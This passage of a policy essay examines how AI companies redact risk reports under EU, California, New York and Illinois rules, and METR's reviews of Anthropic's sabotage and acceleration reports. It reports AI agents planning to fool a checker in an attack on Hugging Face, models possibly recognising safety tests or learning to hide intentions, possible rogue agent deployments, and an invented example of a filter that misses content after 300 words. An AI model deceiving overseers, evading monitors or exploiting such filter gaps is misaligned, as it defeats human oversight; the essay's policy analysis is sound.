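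Their case for publishing the definitions and procedures is strong. A hacker gains almost nothing from knowing what counts as a "covered model" or which officials take part in a review, but a small AI company needs to know whether the rules apply to it. Calling the rules voluntary is not much comfort. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that in June the government had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. The case for publishing the evaluation criteria is less clear, since detailed criteria could reveal much of the classified test.

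Secrecy may also have made the framework worse. The final text contained no process for companies to report incidents publicly when unreleased models cause harm, a gap that became obvious after the Hugging Face attack. Outside readers might well have noticed it in a draft. The companies that saw a draft sent back changes, but they had little incentive to ask to be required to publicise their own accidents.

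The public may not learn the results of the reviews either. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish them or even disclose which companies took part. OpenAI chose to announce that it had submitted Astra. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking why in August.

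Bostrom noted that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that people with access to secrets come to value them as a source of power. Outsiders therefore have reason to want an independent check on national security claims. In the United States, they can ask a court for one. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

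On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government's list of these records includes the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access. The government argues that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. It also warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

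Keeping the partner list secret is easier to defend than keeping the framework secret. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, yet in August an official spoke of the framework as if it were unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the text later, which American rules allow under certain conditions. The government also says it cannot separate out any passage for release, although Trump's published order describes the framework's purpose and the 30-day period. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. A judge can settle such a dispute by reading the seven pages in private and ordering the government to release whatever is harmless.

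## The case for full disclosure to governments and redacted disclosure to the public

Under tiered disclosure, a company gives officials the full text and publishes a version without the sensitive parts. The main argument for this is that a few competent readers are usually enough to check a dangerous passage, which does more harm the more people read it. Suppose a risk report describes a filter in enough detail to help someone get round it. Two officials who understand filters can judge whether it works. Publishing the description would add little to their judgement and might help an attacker. The argument also applies to trade secrets, since officials don't compete with AI companies.

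The public version lets employees, customers and researchers check whether a company keeps its promises. They see much of what the company does, but they can only notice a breach if they know what it promised. For example, if a company publishes a promise to test every model for hacking ability before its staff use it, an engineer who knows that it skipped a test can report the breach. If the government held the only copy of that promise outside the company, officials would probably never find out, because they rely on what the company writes.

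Bommasani and colleagues based their advice to California on the phrase "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under this approach the state lets companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the technical expertise. The state also has them disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify their claims.

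Giving governments the full text and the public a redacted version works only if officials can compare the two and public readers can tell roughly where text is missing. Even then, a handful of officials may be too few to assess questions about loss of control, a subject on which, as Cotra pointed out, nobody yet has a record of judging well.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used or intend to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. That is ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

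Only large developers have to publish a safety framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its risk thresholds, the protections that follow from them, its use of outside assessors, its defences against theft, and the risks from models that only its own staff use. The company reviews the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

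The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

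Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers' reports cover basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card that covers these points meets the requirement.

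A company may redact what it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the removed text for five years.

These grounds for redaction differ from the EU code's. A developer would find it harder to remove an embarrassing safety score as a trade secret than as what the EU code calls "sensitive commercial information", but the public safety ground clearly covers instructions for an attack.

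SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Nor may large developers mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. These rules could limit what companies redact. If a company removed the one test its model failed but kept a sentence about how well the model did overall, a court might well find the remaining text misleading.

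Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. For the biggest developers, the publicity would probably do more harm than the fine.

### What California itself receives

SB 53 doesn't require companies to give the state an unredacted framework or transparency report. Companies must keep the removed text, but the law doesn't name anyone who may ask to see it. The Attorney General could presumably get it in a lawsuit, which may be why the law requires companies to keep it. But the Attorney General would need a reason to sue, and the best evidence might be in the removed text.

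The state gets some documents that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The redaction clause applies only to documents that companies publish, so companies can't use it to black out parts of these summaries. But the company writes the summary, and officials don't automatically see the assessment behind it.

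Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The standard report is short and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

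The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. It covers death or injury from a stolen or altered model or from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so only the deception clause could have required OpenAI to report it. Whether that clause applied is open to dispute, because the agents planned to fool a checker that didn't exist.

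The state can also get information from employees. Staff who work on these risks may tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, and the company is not allowed to punish them for it. An employee who thought a redaction was unjustified could probably report it this way.

The public can't obtain any of these documents through the California Public Records Act. The legislature's stated reason was that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. So officials know more than the public about incidents and models used inside the companies, but for frameworks and released models they normally read the same redacted documents as everyone else.

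*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more positive, and say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The law's text is closer to the critics' account, because it lets California punish false claims but gives officials few ways to discover them.

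### New York and Illinois

New York began with an arrangement closer to the EU's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Developers also had to pay for a yearly independent audit.

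The final law contains neither duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Attorney General lost its role because of a wish to align with California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of SB 53 word for word, including the rule on redactions.

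New York's law is stricter than California's in a few places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. To change the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, they need the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, whereas in California they only have to announce the change. The office can also write rules, and the law allows it to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Officials could perhaps use this power to restore part of what legislators gave up, although the clause doesn't specify that the frameworks must be unredacted.

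Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, and the first to require yearly independent audits, when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted version of whatever the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and take no notes or copies.

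The audit under the Illinois law covers the whole section that contains the redaction rule and the ban on misleading statements. An auditor should therefore check whether the redactions were necessary, which neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to do. This check may be the most useful part of the law, though much depends on how seriously auditors take it.

State officials get less than the auditor does. The company has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a copy it has redacted, and it sends the same redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General (DLA Piper, 2026). Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law allows redactions there too. Yet the law also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests. The drafters evidently expected the state to obtain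 some of these reports, but the law doesn't require companies to hand them over.

| | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What large developers publish | Summaries of the framework and model reports, if and insofar as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework; summaries of risk assessments for new models | As in California, but the framework must go into detail | As in California, plus the yearly audit report and a summary of it |
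| Grounds for removal | Protecting safety and security measures; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | As in California | As in California |
| Must the company mark and explain removals? | No | It must describe and justify them; the law doesn't specify visible marks | As in California | As in California |
| Who sees the full text by default | The AI Office | Nobody outside the company, which keeps removed text for five years | As in California, though the office may consider requiring companies to send it frameworks | The independent auditor |
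| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act; no separate fine for breaching the code | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Summaries in Europe, redactions in California

The EU's regulator gets the full framework, and the public gets a summary. In California, the public and the state's agencies both get the framework itself, with redactions. The EU can therefore more easily check whether a published claim is true, but its public is less able than California's to see that something is missing and ask why.

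The contrast is weaker for individual models. The public gets summaries of the risk assessments in both the EU and California, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to write anything like the EU's model report, so California may have no fuller document to request.

The case is also weaker for frameworks, because a company in California decides how much to put in one. If it never writes a detail down, it has nothing to redact, explain or keep for five years. A cautious lawyer might well advise leaving sensitive details out of the framework, and the published document would then in effect be a summary.

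Many companies have to satisfy both the EU and Californian systems. A company that has signed the EU code already has an unredacted framework ready for the AI Office, and giving California's government a copy would take almost no extra work. The AI Office probably couldn't pass on its own copy because of the AI Act's confidentiality rules. But it could compare the full text with the version the company publishes in California, and would then know more about the redactions than the state government does.

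### How detailed a framework should be

According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, how much detail frameworks contain is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the state's bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks. New York's law requires a description "in detail" but doesn't define how much detail that means.

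One company might promise "appropriate safeguards" for any model with dangerous biological abilities. Another might promise not to release a model that beats a stated score on a virology test until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to break its filters. Only the second company could clearly break its promise. Since SB 53 fines companies for failing to follow their own frameworks, the company that discloses more takes the greater legal risk.

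A minimum standard would remove this advantage of being vague. For each threshold, a framework could state what kind of evidence shows that a model has reached it, what protections must then be in place, and who decides, and little of this would be a trade secret.

The objection to setting standards, that AI changes quickly, applies more to writing particular tests into law than to requiring companies to be specific. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early can lock in policies that don't work and acting too late can leave people exposed to serious harm. But a company can replace an outdated test in its own framework, as long as it publishes the change and the reason within 30 days.

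On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom recommended going further. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A company could then no longer lower its obligations by writing a vaguer framework. The proposals would also widen incident reporting, addressing another gap that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identified. None of this is law yet, and the legislature returns on 7 December, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

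### The Digital Services Act

The EU already has a stricter redaction rule for social media and search engines. Under Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, very large services publish their risk assessments, the measures they took in response, and an independent audit report. They may remove information that might reveal confidential material, create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. If they do, they must give the complete reports to the Commission and a national regulator, with their reasons for the removals.

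In its guidance on this article, the European Commission tells companies to redact only in exceptional cases and to mark each removal visibly, for instance with black bars. It objects to "silent redactions", which the AI code allows. The company must justify every redaction separately and can't claim that a whole risk assessment is confidential.

The guidance also adopts a confidentiality test from EU case law. Information is confidential only if a limited number of people know it, disclosing it is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest in secrecy deserves protection when weighed against the public interest in publication. The Commission may treat a redaction it considers unjustified as a breach of the law.

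Companies that run social networks thus face the kind of balancing test that the drafters removed from the AI code. This is partly because the Digital Services Act, unlike the AI Act, requires companies to publish their risk reports. But that doesn't explain why an AI company that publishes a summary should be free to omit things without saying so. Marking each redaction would make little sense in a summary, which leaves out most of the original anyway. The AI Office could instead ask for a list of the subjects a company omitted for secrecy.

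According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society statement on meaningful transparency of risk assessments* (2024), publication helps outsiders make sure that an assessment is more than a "tick box" exercise and see how it changed the service. But publication is slow. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), labelled a "non-confidential version", covers the period up to 31 May 2024. The first audit reports were due around the start of September, and companies then had three months to publish them, so the public might have had to wait until December. An AI company could easily have replaced its best model by then, so this timetable would suit safety frameworks better than reports on new models.

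### Staff, capture and theft

Sending full reports to officials achieves little if nobody reads them. The chairs of the EU's safety chapter were already worried about overworked staff at the AI Office, and California has given the job to an agency that mostly deals with earthquakes and wildfires. One way to pay for more staff is to charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, as New York and Illinois have chosen to do. Full access should save officials some work, since comparing the full and redacted versions of a report takes less time than reconstructing the missing parts through an investigation.

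Money won't necessarily keep experts in government, though. Among the people who worked on the Carnegie report, Michael Chen has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, has joined OpenAI. These moves aren't improper, and the first has presumably given the state some of the knowledge it needs. But few people can judge a risk report, the companies want to hire them too, and an official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to challenge its redactions.

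Independent auditors have a more direct conflict of interest, because they sign contracts with the companies they assess. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised this problem in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A law she wrote, signed in September, creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Illinois prohibits auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits tying the auditor's pay to the result. The developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year. A fee that every large developer must pay the state is safer in this respect, because no company can withhold it after a critical finding.

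The published version also offers some protection against regulatory capture. If a developer breaks a published promise and the regulator ignores it, journalists and legislators can ask why.

The risk of theft is a better reason to limit what officials hold. An office with the full reports of every leading developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies, who could learn from one break-in what would otherwise take several. The state laws restrict who may read reports on internal use, but that won't stop a capable intruder. California leaves the removed text with the company, which avoids this problem but means officials can't check that text.

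Officials don't necessarily need their own copies. Illinois lets companies require auditors to read on site, and a state could give its officials the same access without making them sue first. The EU might do something similar for frameworks, since companies promise the AI Office "(unredacted) access" in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), and that arguably doesn't require giving the office a copy. Reading on site is inconvenient, particularly for a long report, so it makes most sense for the few passages that could help someone steal a model or defeat a safeguard.

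### Regulators who keep quiet

An official who finds a misleading redaction may never tell the public, either to keep the company's cooperation or to avoid questions about why the office hadn't acted sooner. The state laws make it easy to stay silent because they exempt the incident reports and the summaries about internal use from public-records requests.

California's Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents every year from January 2027, New York's office from 2028 and the Illinois agency from 2029, but their reports can include only anonymised and aggregated information. So few companies train models of this size that any useful detail might identify the company involved, and officials may therefore leave it out.

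Regulators have other ways to make a problem known. In California, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may send incident and employee reports to the legislature and the governor, after considering the risks to secrets and security. The Attorney General can also sue, which normally makes at least some of the allegations public, and is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Wiblin. But regulators don't have to do any of this, and if they say nothing, outsiders can't tell whether they found no problem or didn't look.

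It would also help to require the regulator to state publicly each year, for each large developer, whether the regulator's staff had compared the full documents with the published ones and whether any redaction hid something that would change a reader's view of the risk. The regulator could do this without revealing any secrets. The AI Office already has the documents it needs to start, but California would first have to give its officials the right to read them.

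## What redactions remove: findings of outside reviewers

METR compared the full and public versions of two of Anthropic's risk reports and found that the redactions in both hid little that readers needed. But in November 2026, Anthropic redacted a report that METR had written, removing most of the evidence METR considered most informative. How much important information the redactions removed seems to depend mainly on the question each report was meant to answer.

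### The pilot report of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) examined the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report, along with an internal review and one by METR, as practice for duties it might take on later.

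METR read the report both with and without its redactions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it judged the redactions on four criteria that Anthropic had asked it to use:

- Scope: what kinds of information the company removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the company gives in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
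- Materiality: whether any redacted text matters to a substantive disagreement between the reviewer and the company.

The balance criterion closely resembles the test that the drafters of the EU code dropped.

The redactions were relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each redaction in the text, and METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else had been removed. Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons applied to the redacted text, and thought that publishing it would have added little to transparency or safety, or even done harm.

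METR judged that only two pieces of the redacted information were material. Anthropic had argued that risk was low partly because Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an older model, Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4.1 differed little from Opus 4. To support this, it gave METR one of the two pieces, an estimate of the growth in effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation a company would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its methods. If a company doubles its computing and makes its methods three times as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold. A rival who knew both the sixfold figure and the doubling could work out how much the methods had improved, which is probably why Anthropic kept the estimate private.

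METR recommended summarising this material for the public. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth, and added some details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought it appropriate to withhold the rest. Readers therefore know that METR took the estimate into account, but not what it is. METR couldn't directly verify the estimate, so readers who rely on METR here are also relying on Anthropic.

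The materiality criterion is worded too narrowly because it only covers disagreements. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.1 was low, and said it based this conclusion on redacted information. That information matters to readers even though METR and Anthropic agree about it. METR disclosed its reliance on the information, but a reviewer who followed the criterion literally would not have to. A better criterion would be whether the reviewer could have reached the same verdict from the public text alone. Reviewers could test this by reading the public version and writing down a verdict before opening the full one.

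METR's most useful finding came from asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, not from reading redacted text. One assumption was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. A model penalised for this may learn to hide such intentions instead of losing them. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Comparing the redacted and unredacted drafts would not have exposed the problem, because Anthropic didn't know about it when it wrote them.

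### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security as a reason.

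These corrections are small, but only someone who had read the redacted passages could have made them. Under state laws that require companies to justify redactions, the public can see the stated reason for a redaction but cannot check it.

In all five cases, METR thought that publication would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and it judged the information sufficient for every claim it rated for sufficiency.

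METR objected to Anthropic's reasoning, and readers of the public documents could have raised many of the same objections. One was that Opus 4.6 may have recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and the answers included several facts that were not in Anthropic's report. For example, an automated scan for training exercises that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the exercises, though Anthropic had done a basic human check of those. A test of Opus 4.6's ability to carry out hidden tasks also had flaws that probably made the model look more capable than it was. The public learned of these two facts from METR's own review, which did not assess whether Anthropic should have published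 such information.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing the first draft of METR's review, so METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions of the report. METR (2026) recommends reading the earlier review because it covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both reviews is good practice because readers can see which weaknesses Anthropic fixed only after an outsider noticed them.

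### A report with no redactions to review

METR's next review, in May 2026, covered a section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI models automating research. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, mainly because Opus 4.6 could not replace the company's entry-level researchers. The section contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, but *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence inadequate.

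METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 substantially automating any risky field of science. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. One question was whether Opus 4.6could, with modest improvements to the tools around it, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Respondents who put the chance at 40% and those who put it at 1% would therefore have given the same answer, though the difference matters greatly for a claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

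Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement.

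Secrecy explains only a small part of the gap between the evidence and the conclusion. METR wanted a larger survey with neutral wording and more detailed answers, and an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before dangerous research in other fields. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although progress could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction. Publishing every document Anthropic had would not have met most of these objections, because Anthropic had apparently not done the work.

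Some of the missing evidence did exist, including the questionnaire, results from internal monitoring of the pace of research, and examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 makes. Anthropic showed METR some of this privately, and METR said it was meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, though not enough by itself. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

A report can have no redactions and still omit evidence that would change an expert's estimate. Requiring companies to justify each redaction would not reveal such an omission, but Cotra's proposal to publish the evidence would, as long as someone had gathered it.

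METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in October and November, according to its list of publications. In the first review, METR again questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### Negotiated redactions at four companies

METR wrote its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI agents. METR also wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report.

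METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the text.

METR decided what counted as important and openly explained how. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. It contested redactions only for fairly strong reasons, because it needs good relations with the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information.

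The statement on redactions is probably true, but it covers less than it seems to, because METR's conclusions were about the industry as a whole. If one company monitored its agents much worse than the other three, a customer or regulator would want to know which one. METR could leave out the name without changing any conclusion about the industry, and the statement would still be accurate.

### The acceleration report of November 2026

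From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing and efficiency, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic could redact anything non-public. According to a METR statement quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

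The public version still has the main conclusion, that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also includes the result from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, and that this estimate is also very uncertain.

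Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, such as shortages of computing or data, that might slow progress again. METR says it saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers also disagreed about some of the results. A second opinion would be most useful on these points, but outsiders can't give one without the evidence. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

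Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information. It could also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, he said, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about.

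That reason is plausible. The pilot report was about whether a model was dangerous, and readers could follow most of the answer without knowing how Anthropic trained the model. This time METR was asking why the company was improving so fast, and a full answer would show others how to do the same. Safety and commercial advantage were both reasons to redact here, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have withheld a given passage for safety alone. Labelling each redacted passage with its own reason, as Anthropic did in March, would help a little.

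In one post, thezvi suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, so that legislators could read what was withheld from the public. thezvi also wanted fewer redactions, but accepted them if the alternative was no report.

### The four criteria applied to an example

Suppose a company writes the following in a report on whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The passage and its numbers are invented.

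> We add protections when a model scores above 50% on our virology test. This model scored 62%. We list the 200 questions and their answers below. Our filter stopped 970 of the 1,000 harmful requests our testers wrote. The filter is a smaller model that reads the first 300 words of each answer. We used four times as much effective compute as for the previous model, which has caused no known harm.

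The table applies METR's criteria to the six facts. It uses the broader sense of materiality, which is whether a fact would change a reader's view of the conclusions.

| Fact | Scope of the redaction | Is there a good reason to remove it? | Balance | Is it material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (50%) | One number | Hardly, since it helps neither rivals nor attackers | Publish | Yes |
| Score (62%) | One number | A weak one, that it shows rivals what is possible | Publish | Yes |
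| Test questions | Many pages | Yes, the answers could teach a beginner and later models could learn the test | Withhold, but describe the topics | Only if the test is poor |
| Filter's success rate (97%) | One number | A weak one, that it may encourage persistent attackers | Publish | Yes |
| Filter's method | One sentence | Yes, an attacker would ask for a long answer with the dangerous part at the end | Withhold until the company has fixed it | Yes |
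| Growth in compute (fourfold) | One number | Yes, it helps rivals | Give a range | Yes, in this passage |

If the company publishes the threshold, the score and the success rate, a reader can tell that its own rule required protections and that 3% of the testers' requests got past the filter. The reader couldn't tell whether the company had followed its rule if the threshold were redacted. Without the success rate, the reader would know only that a filter exists.

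The description of the filter's method is the hardest case, because it is material and the company has a good reason to redact it. A reviewer who reads it will realise that the 97% success rate may be mostly luck. Perhaps the testers asked questions with short answers, and the filter would miss almost anything dangerous after the 300th word. The reviewer can't publish this without helping attackers, but can write that the redacted description makes the success rate less reassuring than it looks. Reporting only that the redaction was justified would leave readers with a false impression.

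Whether the compute figure is material depends on the company's argument. Here the company relies on the previous model's clean record, which means less if the new model is a much bigger step forward. A range of three to six times would be enough for a reader to discount that record. If the company had relied only on the test and the filter, the figure would hardly matter. A fixed list of facts that companies may always redact would therefore work badly.

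### Reviewers inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Losing the veto is a real concession by Anthropic, which could have blocked METR's reviews in March and May but didn't. It let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared.

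Staff-like access also helps reviewers find evidence that a company leaves out of its reports altogether. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. They also found that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward. A reviewer who only compared two versions of a document would probably have missed this.

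Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, work for the state. They can order changes, and the bank can't send them away, while METR can only publish what it finds or leave. METR does have more freedom to publish, since bank examiners mostly have to keep their findings secret.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

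Nearly everything an assessor learns inside a company is confidential, so a company that made full use of its right to redact could remove most of a report. An assessor may also find a problem outside the agreed scope and have no right to pursue it. Delay can do as much damage as redaction, because a warning about a model that only employees use loses much of its value once the company has replaced the model.

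The acceleration report doesn't show how Anthropic will interpret "narrow", because McCandlish said that work on the report began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. But a similar dispute is likely. If METR's embedded staff write about the causes of faster progress, Anthropic will have the same reasons to remove the evidence, and removing most of the key evidence would be hard to call narrow.

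### Consent and the small number of cases

METR needs the companies' permission to see anything confidential, but its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show little sign of direct censorship. Anthropic changed nothing in the pilot review or the May review, and in March METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5. METR's restraint is probably the bigger problem, since it says it chose not to contest some redactions in the four-company report.

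The sample is also tiny. METR has published detailed judgements on the redactions in two sabotage reports, both by Anthropic. It found that none of the five redactions in March hid anything that would have significantly improved the public's understanding. Even if those five were a random sample of all redactions, up to 45% of redactions could hide something important. At that rate, a sample of five would contain only harmless redactions about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

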